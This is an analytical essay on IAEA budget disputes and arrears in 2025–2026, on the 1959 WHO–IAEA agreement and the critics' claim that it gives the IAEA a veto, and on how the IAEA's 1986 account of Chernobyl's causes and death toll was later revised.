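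Large contributors mostly want to hold the total budget down. John Carlson and John Tilemann, two former officials with long experience of the Agency, describe how these contributors did so in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a newspaper column from September 2026. Since the 1960s, the main Western contributors to UN bodies have coordinated through a caucus called the Geneva Group. In the 1980s the group began to insist on zero real growth, meaning budgets rise only with inflation. It later moved to zero nominal growth, which keeps the sum in euros the same, so inflation reduces what it can buy.

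When money is tight, these contributors tend to protect safeguards. The EU (2026) argued in the Agency's budget committee that safeguards agreements impose legal obligations, and that meeting them will probably cost more as the amount of nuclear material under inspection grows. Inspections are also harder to postpone than training courses. Carlson and Tilemann add that some governments insisted on low budgets and then made voluntary payments to the programmes they considered vital. This limited their mandatory payments and let them influence where the extra money went.

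Nuclear security has fared worst in the regular budget, which provides €7.3 million for it in 2026. The Agency needs another €43.0 million from donors, about 85 per cent of the total. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the programme's rapid growth after the attacks of 11 September 2001. States that resist moving it into the regular budget usually argue that guarding nuclear sites is each country's own responsibility, that the Statute doesn't list it among the Agency's functions, and that dues spent on it would leave less for development. The Group of 77 does not include security among the three statutory pillars it names for the budget. The EU complains that the work relies too heavily on donations.

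### Shielding poorer members from the cost of safeguards

For several decades the Agency also charged poorer members less for safeguards, an arrangement known as shielding. From the 1970s it divided each member's dues into a part for safeguards and a part for everything else. Shielded countries paid their normal share of everything else but a reduced share of safeguards, and richer members made up the difference.

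Suppose a country's normal share of the budget was 0.1 per cent and shielding halved its safeguards rate. It would pay about €86,000 of today's €171.4 million safeguards budget instead of €171,000. Richer countries would cover the other €85,000 or so.

Shielding made safeguards easier for poorer states to accept, since other members paid most of any increase. But the members paying were largely the ones asking for the increase, and they resented covering the poorer states' share as well. From 2000 the General Conference began to phase out the arrangement, gradually raising shielded members' bills towards their normal share. As their discount shrinks, these members have a more direct financial reason to ask what safeguards cost, in addition to their older concern that safeguards take resources away from promotion.

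### The 2026–2027 budget, from proposal to compromise

The Secretariat opened negotiations on the latest two-year budget by proposing zero real growth. Under the Agency's usual method, this meant adding 3.8 per cent each year for rising prices. The method combines a forecast of euro-area inflation with a correction factor, which was 1.8 per cent this time.

Member states would not pay for the price adjustment and agreed instead on zero nominal growth, which kept the regular budget at its 2025 level of €442.1 million. The Agency puts the reduction at €51.0 million over the two years. About €17 million falls in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, which is higher because the second increase would have come on top of the first.

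Members' total dues stay at the 2025 level of €439.0 million a year for two years, with no increase for inflation. The large contributors gained the most from this freeze.

The Group of 77 says both the regular budget and the allocation for technical cooperation are below what it considers necessary. But the freeze applied to every programme, so safeguards did not grow at the expense of promotion. The Board also recorded that leaving out the price adjustment was "without prejudice" to the usual method, and the Group has repeated that the budget sets no precedent. If the budget is not treated as a precedent, the Group can ask for the adjustment again in the next round.

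Safeguards kept their 39 per cent share but got no increase to match their workload. Within the safeguards programme, the Agency moved about €178,000 from other verification work to inspections. Nuclear security got no increase in the regular budget apart from one euro, which is due to rounding.

The argument resumed in May 2026 over the draft budget update for 2027. The EU warned that successive budgets of this kind mean real cuts and will eventually affect programmes, but it supported the draft "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 took note of the draft and repeated its reservations. Neither the main Western donors nor the main recipients of assistance seemed to think the amount was enough, but neither group would hold up the budget over it.

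### Late payments in 2025 and 2026

The Agency depends on its members paying their contributions. It ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024, but the problem soon returned. In November 2025, after Grossi reported a "serious liquidity situation", the EU (2025) told the Board that all EU members had paid in full. According to the summary on AllMind, overdue contributions stood at about €135 million in late 2025, which would be close to a third of a year's regular budget.

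By June 2026 the Agency's finances had worsened, and Grossi told the Board that it had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, as the EU (2026) pointed out at the same meeting. Carlson and Tilemann name two of these contributors as the United States and China, whose dues together make up 45 per cent of the total and which have increasingly paid late. China's position is awkward because it also joins the Group of 77 in statements calling on all members to pay on time and in full.

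A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years behind on its contributions, so a large contributor can pay many months late without formal consequences. The Agency can postpone few of its own costs, because staff account for 74 per cent of its operating budget. The Secretariat has proposed raising the Agency's cash reserve, the Working Capital Fund, to one month's worth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, less than a fifth of what the United States and China together owe in a year.

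American policy towards the Agency has been mixed. For the 2025 financial year, the United States planned to pay all of the roughly $33 million it still owed the IAEA, but none of the $270 million it owed to the UN's regular budget. It seems to have given the Agency some protection, perhaps because it values the Agency's inspections.

That protection may be weakening. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, October 2026) describes American limits on funding for two leading non-proliferation agencies, presumably the IAEA and the body that oversees the chemical weapons ban.

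Grossi has to ask Washington for money for the IAEA and for political support in his campaign for UN Secretary-General. In August 2026, while the IAEA was also waiting for American money, he discussed the payments that the United States had withheld from the UN. He said he did not find the policy "illogical", given how much the country pays and how little it likes the UN's direction, but added that dues are an obligation (quoted in TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*).

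### What the budget can tell us about bias

Safety, excluding nuclear security, gets only about 8 per cent of the regular budget. The gap between safety and safeguards spending mostly reflects the work each involves rather than neglect of safety. Safeguards inspectors have to visit hundreds of sites year after year, while the Agency can distribute a finished safety standard at little cost and national regulators do the inspecting.

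A fairer comparison is between work on the safety of nuclear installations, which gets €12.2 million from the regular budget, and work on nuclear power, which gets €11.0 million. With technical cooperation and unfunded plans included, the totals are €28.4 million and €24.6 million. The comparison is rough, since other lines in the nuclear power programme also help countries to plan reactors, but it gives no sign that the Agency underfunds safety to pay for promotion.

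The figures do give a reason to worry about staffing. In his foreword to the budget, Grossi expects demand for safety, security and safeguards work to keep rising, and cites commitments to triple nuclear power capacity. If promotion succeeds while the budget stays frozen, the same number of safety staff, or fewer, will have to advise on more reactors. Safety work could then get worse even if no one softens a judgement to please the industry.

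Most of the pressure for promotional spending comes from countries that pay little into the Agency's budget, and they mainly want it for medicine and farming. The Western governments that pay the most have pushed for restraint and for safeguards. They may still favour the nuclear industry in other ways, but the regular budget is poor evidence that they pay the Agency to promote it.

Earmarked gifts are a more plausible source of influence. The Group of 77 warns that relying on them too heavily could harm the Agency's independence, and Carlson and Tilemann say they risk giving donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. Neither gives an example of a donor changing a safety standard or the findings of a review. Safety work, excluding nuclear security, depends on gifts for about a third of the running costs it hopes to cover from dues and gifts. The nuclear power programme depends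 on gifts for about the same share, so donors have no obvious additional influence over safety compared with nuclear power.

Donors can clearly decide which work goes ahead. Without them, the Agency's nuclear security work would be a fraction of its present size. Their choices could also distort safety work, even if every report were honest. A government might, for example, pay for help with licensing new reactors but not for a study of flood defences at old ones. To show that this happens, critics would need to compare the safety work that donors fund with the proposals that found no donor. They would need to examine particular reviews to show that donations change conclusions. The Fukushima reviews are one example, since Japan has funded some of the Agency's work there.

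The clearest recent report of a country using money as pressure concerns general funding rather than an earmarked gift. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a General Conference resolution condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had lobbied hard against the resolution and had reportedly threatened to reduce its funding for the Agency if it passed and the Agency moved to curtail Israel's rights (Israel National News, *US pressure forces Iran to back down on anti-Israel measure at IAEA*). The draft had some bearing on safety because it also said that states must not attack peaceful nuclear facilities, but the dispute was about Iran and Israel, not promoting nuclear energy.

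## The 1959 agreement between the WHO and the IAEA

Beyond Nuclear charges that the IAEA suppresses findings by the World Health Organization (WHO), based on a short agreement the two bodies made in 1959. Most of the agreement's thirteen articles deal with meetings, staff and paperwork. Opponents of nuclear power have protested against a few of the others for more than twenty-five years because they believe these articles let the IAEA, which promotes nuclear power, decide what the WHO may study.

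The agreement followed the quarrel of the mid-1950s, when the WHO and the ILO resisted handing their radiation work to a new agency. The IAEA's General Conference approved it on 1 October 1958, in a resolution that also approved agreements with the ILO and the UN bodies for food and agriculture (FAO), education and science (UNESCO) and weather (WMO) (*Relations with Specialized Agencies*, IAEA, 1958). The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, approved the WHO agreement on 28 May 1959.

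### What the two bodies agreed

The agreement's full text is in the WHO's *Agreements with Other Intergovernmental Organizations*. In Article I(2), the WHO recognises that the IAEA has "the primary responsibility" for encouraging and coordinating research on atomic energy and its peaceful use. The same sentence makes this "without prejudice" to the WHO's right to carry out international health work, including research, "in all its aspects".

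Under Article I(3), whenever either body plans a programme on a subject in which the other "has or may have a substantial interest", it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

Article III requires the staffs of the WHO and the IAEA to keep each other fully informed of planned work that may interest both, but either body may withhold information if it judges that sharing it would break a confidence or disrupt its operations. Under Articles VI and VII, the two bodies also consult on how to avoid overlapping services and undertake to avoid "undesirable duplication" of statistics.

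Under Article XII, either organization may end the agreement only if one of them has requested a revision and the two cannot agree on it. The one leaving must give notice by 30 June to end the agreement on 31 December of that year. Critics and defenders often omit the revision requirement and say that either side can leave by giving notice. The IAEA cannot keep the WHO in the agreement by refusing to negotiate, because failure to agree on a revision allows either side to leave.

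### Does the IAEA have a veto?

In 2009 the writer Oliver Tickell argued in The Guardian that the agreement gives the IAEA "an effective veto" over anything the WHO does that relates to nuclear power. He accepted that the wording looks even-handed but said its effect had been one-sided.

IndependentWHO, a coalition of health and anti-nuclear groups, takes much the same view. The Inter Press Service's *Fukushima, Chernobyl Raise Questions about WHO's Role* (2011) reports the coalition's claim that the agreement makes the WHO "subservient" and prevents it from taking any initiative to protect health. In April 2007 the coalition's supporters began a vigil outside the WHO's headquarters in Geneva, where one to three people stood from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every working day.

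The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group in Washington, asked for amendments in March 2000. Its *Conflicting Mandates, Co-Opted Studies* describes Article I(3) as a requirement that the IAEA agree to any WHO programme on the health effects of nuclear energy.

Article I(3) requires the WHO and the IAEA to consult each other, but it does not require them to agree. "With a view to" describes the purpose of the consultation, and no clause makes a programme wait for consent or names an arbitrator. If the WHO planned a survey of leukaemia near reactors and the IAEA objected to the design, the WHO would have to listen and try in good faith to settle the matter, but it could go ahead if the talks failed. Because the duty applies equally to both organizations, an article that let the IAEA block a cancer study would also let the WHO block an IAEA reactor programme with consequences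 for health, a power the critics do not claim the WHO has.

The words "without prejudice" are in paragraph 2 and do not expressly govern paragraph 3, as critics could point out, but paragraph 3 requires only consultation even when read by itself.

The WHO published an answer in February 2001, denying that the agreement implies "a submission of one organization to the authority of the other". The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, quotes this statement in an article that is otherwise hostile to the WHO. The WHO's reading of the text seems right. But if the phrase about mutual agreement gives the IAEA no power, the two bodies could delete it without losing anything, as NIRS has more or less asked them to do.

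### How other UN agreements compare

UN bodies signed many agreements of this kind, so it is possible to check whether the WHO accepted unusual terms.

| Agreement | When a body must consult on its plans | Aim or timing of the consultation | How a party can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO and UNESCO (1948) | When it is unclear which body is responsible | To adjust the matter by mutual agreement | By notice, if talks on revision fail |
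| WHO and ILO (1948) | Regularly, on matters of common interest | None stated | By notice, if talks on revision fail |
| IAEA and FAO (1958 text) | When the other has or may have a substantial interest | Before making the programme final | No exit clause |
| IAEA and UNESCO (1958) | When the other has or may have a substantial interest | Before adopting the programme | By notice, without conditions |
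| WHO and IAEA (1959) | When the other has or may have a substantial interest | To adjust the matter by mutual agreement | By notice, if talks on revision fail |

The phrase that campaigners dislike most had appeared in the WHO's agreement with UNESCO ten years earlier. A 1953 agreement between the WHO and a committee on military medicine, in the records of the UN Economic and Social Council, also provides for consultation to settle doubts by mutual agreement. The IAEA's agreements with the FAO and with UNESCO lack the phrase; the UNESCO agreement is in the UN Economic and Social Council's *Inter-Agency Agreements and Agreements between Agencies and Other Inter-Governmental Organizations* (1958). The wording therefore probably came from clauses the WHO already used rather than from IAEA lawyers trying to protect nuclear power.

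The comparison also supports the critics a little. The WHO and UNESCO have to seek mutual agreement only when they are unsure which of them is responsible for something. Under the 1959 agreement, the WHO and the IAEA have to seek it whenever one of them wants to start something in which the other may have a "substantial interest". This much broader condition, which also appears in the IAEA's other agreements, covers almost any research on radiation and health. The 1959 agreement is therefore the most demanding of the five for a body that wants to start something new.

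The phrase "primary responsibility" is less unusual. UNESCO recognised the IAEA's primary responsibility for atomic energy in very similar words, while keeping its own right to deal with physics teaching and pure research. In 1948, UNESCO had also recognised the WHO's "primary responsibility" for encouraging research and education in health and medicine. That does not seem to mean that UNESCO needs the WHO's permission to support biology.

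### Confidential data and duplicate studies

The IAEA's agreements with the FAO and UNESCO contain the same confidentiality clause, and the *Agreement Governing the Relationship between the United Nations and the IAEA* (1957) has a near-identical one, so the clause was not written with the WHO in mind. It allows each body to keep information from the other but doesn't stop either from publishing its own findings.

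The confidentiality clause could still do harm. If a government gave the IAEA radiation measurements in confidence, the IAEA could refuse to pass them to the WHO, and epidemiologists need dose data to link illness to radiation. NIRS wanted to limit secrecy to information with no bearing on the health or environmental risks of nuclear energy. That would solve the problem, but it might also expose patients' medical records and lead governments to share less information.

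The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung describes a tighter restriction in the IAEA's later agreements with Japan's foreign ministry, Fukushima Prefecture and Fukushima Medical University. It says these bar each party from publishing confidential material without the other's express consent. That limits what the public can learn, whereas the 1959 clause limits only what the WHO and the IAEA must tell each other.

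A petition published by NIRS before the May 2007 World Health Assembly asked for the removal of Article VII, on statistics. The request had some merit, because duplication can be valuable in epidemiology. A second team that independently counts the same cancers may find what the first missed, and an official could discourage that work by calling it "undesirable duplication". However, the WHO had accepted similar language from the ILO and the FAO in 1948.

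### Could the WHO have deferred without a veto?

A more modest criticism is that the WHO got used to leaving radiation work to the IAEA, which had more money and nuclear expertise. This is harder to disprove, since an official who expects the IAEA to object to a study may never propose it. The provision on overlapping services may also matter more than the supposed veto. Most governments belong to both bodies, and the provision gives them a defensible reason not to pay for a second group of radiation specialists in Geneva.

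The WHO's capacity seems to have been small. Wladimir Tchertkoff, a journalist who has made seven documentaries about Chernobyl, told Inter Press Service in 2011 that the WHO had only five people to deal with Fukushima, two of them inexperienced graduates. The figure comes from an opponent, and the WHO did not respond to Inter Press Service's request for an interview.

The WHO's funding can explain its small radiation staff without reference to the 1959 agreement. For decades, the WHO has received most of its money as voluntary contributions, largely earmarked by donors, so subjects that few donors care about tend to be underfunded. Ending the agreement would not give the WHO more epidemiologists, and it would release the IAEA from its duty to keep the WHO informed.

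In the same Inter Press Service article, Jean Ziegler, a Swiss academic who was then vice-president of the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee, went further and said the WHO's position is that it has no responsibility for the victims of a nuclear accident. The WHO's *International framework for response* contradicts him, describing a network that provides emergency medical support after radiation accidents, even for a single badly overexposed person. But the IAEA is the prime coordinating agency in such emergencies, so the WHO usually works within a response led by another organization.

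#### After Chernobyl

In June 1989, three years after the Chernobyl explosion, the WHO sent a small team of experts to the heavily contaminated areas at the Soviet government's request. This was late, but IndependentWHO is wrong to say that the WHO waited five years, a claim repeated in Down To Earth's *At atom's mercy*. The experts suggested that many of the illnesses local doctors blamed on radiation had more to do with stress. They reached this view before the IAEA led the international field study of 1990, so the WHO could offer premature reassurance without the IAEA's help. A shared outlook among radiation specialists explains this better than an IAEA veto does.

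The WHO's own Chernobyl health programme, run from Geneva, began in 1991, mostly with Japanese money. NIRS complains that it ended just when some radiation-induced cancers would have started to appear. The WHO's European office was pursuing a separate inquiry. In September 1992 one of its radiation scientists, Keith Baverstock, and several colleagues wrote in Nature to support a report by Belarusian doctors of a sharp rise in thyroid cancer among children. The WHO was clearly divided, but the agreement did not keep this unwelcome finding out of print.

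Baverstock later became the critics' main example of a silenced scientist. Tickell writes that the WHO sacked him in 2003 after he warned managers that the standard risk models understated the danger of radiation. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung says that censorship and vilification prompted him to leave. The dispute was about depleted uranium weapons and, in Tickell's account, veterans of nuclear tests, rather than the power reactors that the IAEA promotes. Neither account describes any intervention by the IAEA. If the WHO did silence him, the pressure may have come from governments that wanted to defend their armed forces.

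Tickell also complains that the WHO never published the full proceedings of conferences on Chernobyl in Geneva in 1995 and Kyiv in 2001, although he notes that a WHO spokesman had claimed otherwise. NIRS makes a similar complaint about a 1995 conference but describes it as an IAEA event in Vienna. Even if the proceedings did go unpublished, that alone would not show that the IAEA was the reason.

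Critics of the 1959 agreement have weaker evidence than investigators had of tobacco companies' ties to the WHO. Ziegler pointed out that an inquiry set up by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of the WHO, had found that some staff took money from tobacco companies. The investigators could use the companies' own papers, which lawsuits in the United States had made public. The critics have no comparable documents, such as a letter in which the IAEA objects to a study and a reply in which the WHO drops it.

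#### The 2013 Fukushima assessment

In February 2013 the WHO published an assessment of the health risks from Fukushima, two years before the IAEA's main report on the accident. It estimated that in the most contaminated places it studied, the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer rose by up to about 70 per cent for girls exposed as infants. Because thyroid cancer is uncommon, this meant an increase from roughly 0.75 per cent to 1.25 per cent, or five extra cases per 1,000 girls. The estimated relative increases for other cancers were much smaller, at about 7 per cent for leukaemia in boys exposed as infants and 4 per cent for all solid cancers in girls. Outside the most affected areas, the WHO expected no observable rise in cancer.

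Japan's environment ministry complained that the WHO had exaggerated the risk by assuming that people stayed in places they had actually left and ate food the government had banned, while Greenpeace complained that the WHO had played the risk down. The WHO's cautious assumptions annoyed Japan, an important member of both agencies, which suggests that the WHO did not need the IAEA's approval. UNSCEAR, working with more data, published lower dose estimates in 2014 and expected no discernible rise in cancer rates overall. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung treats that report as more evidence of IAEA influence, but it wrongly places UNSCEAR, a General Assembly committee, under the IAEA.

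The assessment had serious gaps. It relied heavily on data from the Japanese authorities, and it gave no dose estimates for people who had lived within 20 kilometres of the plant, on the grounds that most had left quickly. Some of these people had the most reason to want an estimate. The WHO depended on a government for its data, not on the IAEA, and would have depended on it just as much without the 1959 agreement.

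Unease about the WHO's work extends beyond campaigners. In June 2014 Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, wrote that the full truth about Chernobyl and Fukushima might not have been told. He thought the WHO had a responsibility to uncover it, even if member states or related agencies found it uncomfortable.

### The World Health Assembly takes up radiation again

Radiation came up several times at the 2025 World Health Assembly. A resolution on medical imaging described the regulation of imaging radiation as "fragmented or weak in some countries" (World Health Assembly, 2025). A draft resolution on nuclear war, also before the Assembly, cited the WHO's 1983 study of the effects of such a war on health and health services (World Health Assembly, 2025). The WHO produced that study at a tense point in the Cold War, while the 1959 agreement was in force, though the IAEA does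 not promote nuclear weapons.

A broader decision followed on 23 May 2026, when the World Health Assembly adopted resolution WHA79.13, *Radiation and health* (2026). Its footnotes list earlier resolutions on the subject going back to 1960, although the WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026) calls it the Assembly's first on radiation and health. The resolution was new in taking a single approach to both ionising radiation, the kind reactors and X-ray machines produce, and non-ionising radiation, such as ultraviolet light. The WHO's update mentions no vote against it.

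The resolution affirms the WHO's "principal role in providing guidance on radiation and health", in collaboration with the IAEA, UNSCEAR and others. This is compatible with the IAEA's "primary responsibility" in the 1959 agreement, which concerns the peaceful use of atomic energy rather than health guidance, although the wording sounds like a reply to it. The affirmation is in the preamble, which gives no instructions. The resolution doesn't mention the 1959 agreement. The Assembly could have told the WHO's Director-General to ask the IAEA for a revision under Article XII, but didn't. Tickell had already noted in 2009 that IndependentWHO struggled to win support from the WHO's member states.

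The more useful part requires the Director-General to map the roles and mandates of the bodies working on radiation and health worldwide, and to identify gaps. The Director-General must draw particular attention to the WHO's own mandate and report in 2028 with any recommendations for further action. The WHO is to do this with the relevant international organisations, so the IAEA will presumably help to describe the limits of its own role.

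The chair of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most national dose limits, went to Geneva to support the resolution, according to ICRP's *Chair Werner Rühm Attends World Health Assembly to Support Resolution* (2026). The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection also welcomed it in *WHO Resolution on Radiation Protection* (2026).

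This support is unlikely to reassure the WHO's harshest critics. Tickell relayed claims from the European Committee on Radiation Risk, a private group, that the ICRP's models understate the harm from low levels of internal radiation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Most radiation scientists reject this, and for anyone who agrees with them, the WHO's failure to endorse such estimates is no sign that the IAEA has silenced it. Critics who believe the claims will distrust WHO guidance based on those models, whatever happens to the agreement with the IAEA.

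The resolution provides no money or staff, and the WHO is short of both. In 2025 the Assembly approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed. The WHO could still use the mapping to answer the question about deference fairly cheaply, by searching its files and publishing records of the consultations it has held under Article I(3), including what it proposed, what the IAEA said and what changed afterwards. The Assembly has not asked for those records, but any member state could request them before 2028.

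## The IAEA's first account of Chernobyl, 1986 to 1992

After the fourth reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the IAEA had to judge what had caused the explosion and how many people would eventually die. It published its first conclusions that September. In 1992 it corrected its account of the cause but did not revisit the forecast of deaths.

### The meeting in Vienna

Hans Blix, then Director General, visited Moscow in early May, when the Soviet government offered to share information. The Board called a meeting of experts, held in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. More than 500 specialists came from 62 countries and 21 international organisations. The British delegate Gittus (1986) recorded in *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* that the audience filled two rooms, and that people in one of them watched on closed-circuit television. Blix assured the delegates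 that nobody would ask them to endorse a resolution.

Valery Legasov led a Soviet delegation of 28. He was deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which had given scientific advice on the reactor's design and so had a stake in the verdict. The delegation brought a long report with estimates of the radioactivity released and the doses people had received. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called the report "very frank". It also included a defence of nuclear power, on the grounds that giving it up would mean burning more fossil fuel and causing more disease.

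The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the Director General, then had a week to write the Agency's account. Soviet experts stayed on to help, and the IAEA's catalogue describes the result as an "agreed report". The *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) is usually known as INSAG-1.

### Two faults in the reactor

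The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow neutrons so that they would split more uranium atoms and keep the chain reaction going. Water cooled the reactor and absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer of them, so the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, the "voids" being steam bubbles. In most Western reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction slows when the water boils away.

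Other effects in an RBMK normally outweighed this one at full power, but not at low power with few control rods in the core.

The second fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction when operators lower them into the core. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite attached below, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was raised. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the graphite moved down and pushed out that water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could briefly grow stronger. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

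On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine that had lost its steam could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. The reactor's power fell too far, and they withdrew most of the control rods to raise it again. They ran the test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700 to 1,000. Steam built up in the core, and when someone ordered an emergency shutdown, nearly all the rods started from a position where inserting them could increase the reactor's power.

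### What the Soviet delegation left out

The Soviet report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986), listed the possibility of a positive void coefficient among the reactor's shortcomings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported that Legasov, speaking in Vienna, said the designers had made "a tremendous psychological mistake" by failing to foresee that operators would break so many rules.

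The delegation did not reveal the fault in the rods. Abagyan and colleagues wrote that the rods moved slowly but that their large number made up for it, and that the emergency system acted fast enough to counter a rise in the reaction.

Soviet leaders had heard a different account less than eight weeks earlier. Working notes from a meeting of the Politburo of the CC CPSU (1986) record a briefing that Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, gave the Communist Party's ruling committee on 3 July. He presented the findings of the government commission on the accident, which put most of the blame on the staff but also reported serious design flaws. One flaw was that the rods could strengthen the void effect as they began to enter the core. Experts working for the commission expected an international inspection to leave the reactor "ostracized".

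The report for Vienna drew on the same commission's conclusions, so the omission looks deliberate, though it is unclear who decided on it. The delegation did announce some of the remedies. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Legasov told the meeting Soviet engineers were increasing the number and length of the control rods at other RBMK plants.

Soviet experts told INSAG that safety rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed in April, and Shcherbina had described it to the Politburo in July as new. But some of the false information may have been honest error. Shcherbina also told the Politburo that switching off the emergency cooling system was categorically prohibited, which later turned out to be wrong, so the commission had apparently misjudged the operators in private too.

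### How INSAG changed its mind

INSAG-1 blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", together with features of the reactor that made their effects worse. Its first recommendation was to design plants to be as immune as possible to operators' mistakes. It also warned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. But it accepted the Soviet explanation as plausible and did not try to work out alternatives.

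Some analysts could not reproduce the reported power surge from the void effect alone, so they looked for another cause and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at an IAEA conference in Vienna in 1987. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found it in 1983, and the chief designer had then promised changes but never made them.

The IAEA published INSAG's revised account, *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7), in November 1992. Its annexes included two Soviet investigations, one led by Nikolai Shteynberg for the Soviet safety regulator and the other by a group under Armen Abagyan, whose name came first on the 1986 Soviet report. INSAG-7 dropped several of the charges against the operators.

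| Charge | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule against it, though there should have been |
| Letting power collapse before the test | Operator error | Probably not an operator error; cause unknown |
| Switching off emergency cooling | A violation | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
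| Leaving too few rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but the staff did not know its full danger |

INSAG-7 put much more weight on the reactor's design, which had fallen short of the Soviet Union's own standards. The report called it "reprehensible" that the rod fault had gone uncorrected for so long. It also criticised a regulator too weak to resist pressure for electricity production, and poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. INSAG had coined the term "safety culture" in its first report to describe the attitudes and working habits that make safety a priority. Accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and in another Chernobyl reactor in 1982 had already exposed weaknesses in the RBMK, but they led to few changes.

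INSAG still criticized the operators, chiefly for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in an unexpected condition. It also insisted that it was not retracting its first report. That understated the revision, because INSAG had dropped many specific accusations, some against men who had died after the accident.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test, thought the correction did not go far enough. In Nuclear Engineering International, he recalled writing to the IAEA's Director General in 1987 to dispute a technical claim about the cooling water. He also complained there that the plant's documents gave no warning that the emergency system could have the opposite of its intended effect. Dyatlov had his own reputation to defend, but INSAG-7 supports this complaint.

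### The first forecasts of cancer deaths

The Soviet report also contained the data for the first official forecast of deaths. An annex estimated collective doses for about 75 million people in the European part of the Soviet Union. Pflugbeil reproduces the figures in *Chernobyl* (2006). Of the estimated total of 2.4 million person-sieverts, caesium in food accounted for 2.1 million over 70 years and external radiation for about 300,000 over 50 years.

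INSAG used a risk of 1 per cent per sievert, which gives about 24,000 deaths when applied to the Soviet total for collective dose. Pflugbeil, the president of a German radiation-protection society and a severe critic of the IAEA, gets about 30,000 from a slightly higher factor that he attributes to the ICRP.

At the meeting, many experts objected to the estimate that people would receive seven times as much radiation from food as from outside the body. Experience with fallout from weapons tests suggested that the two doses would be about equal. The Soviet scientists had deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that people ate only local produce. They calculated individual doses of around 30 millisieverts in one badly affected region, but measurements of caesium in people's bodies showed that half would receive about 3 millisieverts or less. INSAG-1 therefore suggested that the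 collective dose from food could be about a tenth of the estimate.

| Estimate of the food dose | Total collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths at 1% per sievert | Deaths at 5% per sievert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet report | 2.4 million | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| Tenfold reduction | 0.5 million | 5,000 | 25,000 |

INSAG had scientific grounds for the reduction and also printed the higher dose. Its report does not name the experts who objected, so readers cannot tell from it whether any IAEA official pressed for the change. Critics would need minutes or letters from the meeting to show that the lower figure was a political bargain.

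UNSCEAR's later work also points to a lower dose. In 1988 it estimated about 600,000 person-sieverts for the whole northern hemisphere, a quarter of the Soviet figure for just part of the Soviet Union. But UNSCEAR was not entirely separate from the people who had met in Vienna. Leonid Ilyin, who co-wrote the 1986 Soviet report, represented the Soviet Union on UNSCEAR for many years.

INSAG's presentation of the result is easier to criticise. It estimated about 170 extra cancer deaths among the 135,000 people evacuated from around the plant, on top of the 27,000 expected anyway. For the other 75 million people, it gave the increase in cancer deaths only as a percentage, 0.03 to 0.15 per cent, and its summary favoured the lower end. About 15 million of those people would normally die of cancer, so the range means roughly 4,500 to 22,500 extra deaths.

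The Agency's main report never spelled out the high estimate, but Pflugbeil notes that Morris Rosen, a senior IAEA safety official, gave numbers close to 30,000 in the Agency's Bulletin in 1986. If so, the Agency was not hiding the estimate from the public.

INSAG's forecast also did not yet cover countries outside the Soviet Union, and it left out the liquidators, the roughly 600,000 workers and soldiers who took part in the emergency response and clean-up. INSAG expected deaths from thyroid cancer to rise by about 1 per cent, but most people survive the disease, so that figure gave little idea of how many children might fall ill.

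In 1990 ICRP raised its risk factor to about 5 per cent per sievert, which would bring the lower forecast back up to about 25,000. INSAG-7 came out in 1992 but covered only the causes of the accident. By then the Agency had examined health in a separate field study.

### Why the first account was wrong

Soviet secrecy best explains the mistake about the cause. INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if the Soviet delegation had revealed the design of the rods. Secrecy affected the health data too. Pflugbeil quotes a Soviet health ministry order of 27 June 1986 that classified information about the accident, medical treatment and the contamination of clean-up workers.

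The data were also poor. Soviet scientists had built their account of the explosion on a computer model adjusted to sparse and inaccurate readings from the plant. INSAG could have waited for better evidence, but Blix wanted a report ready for the Board in September.

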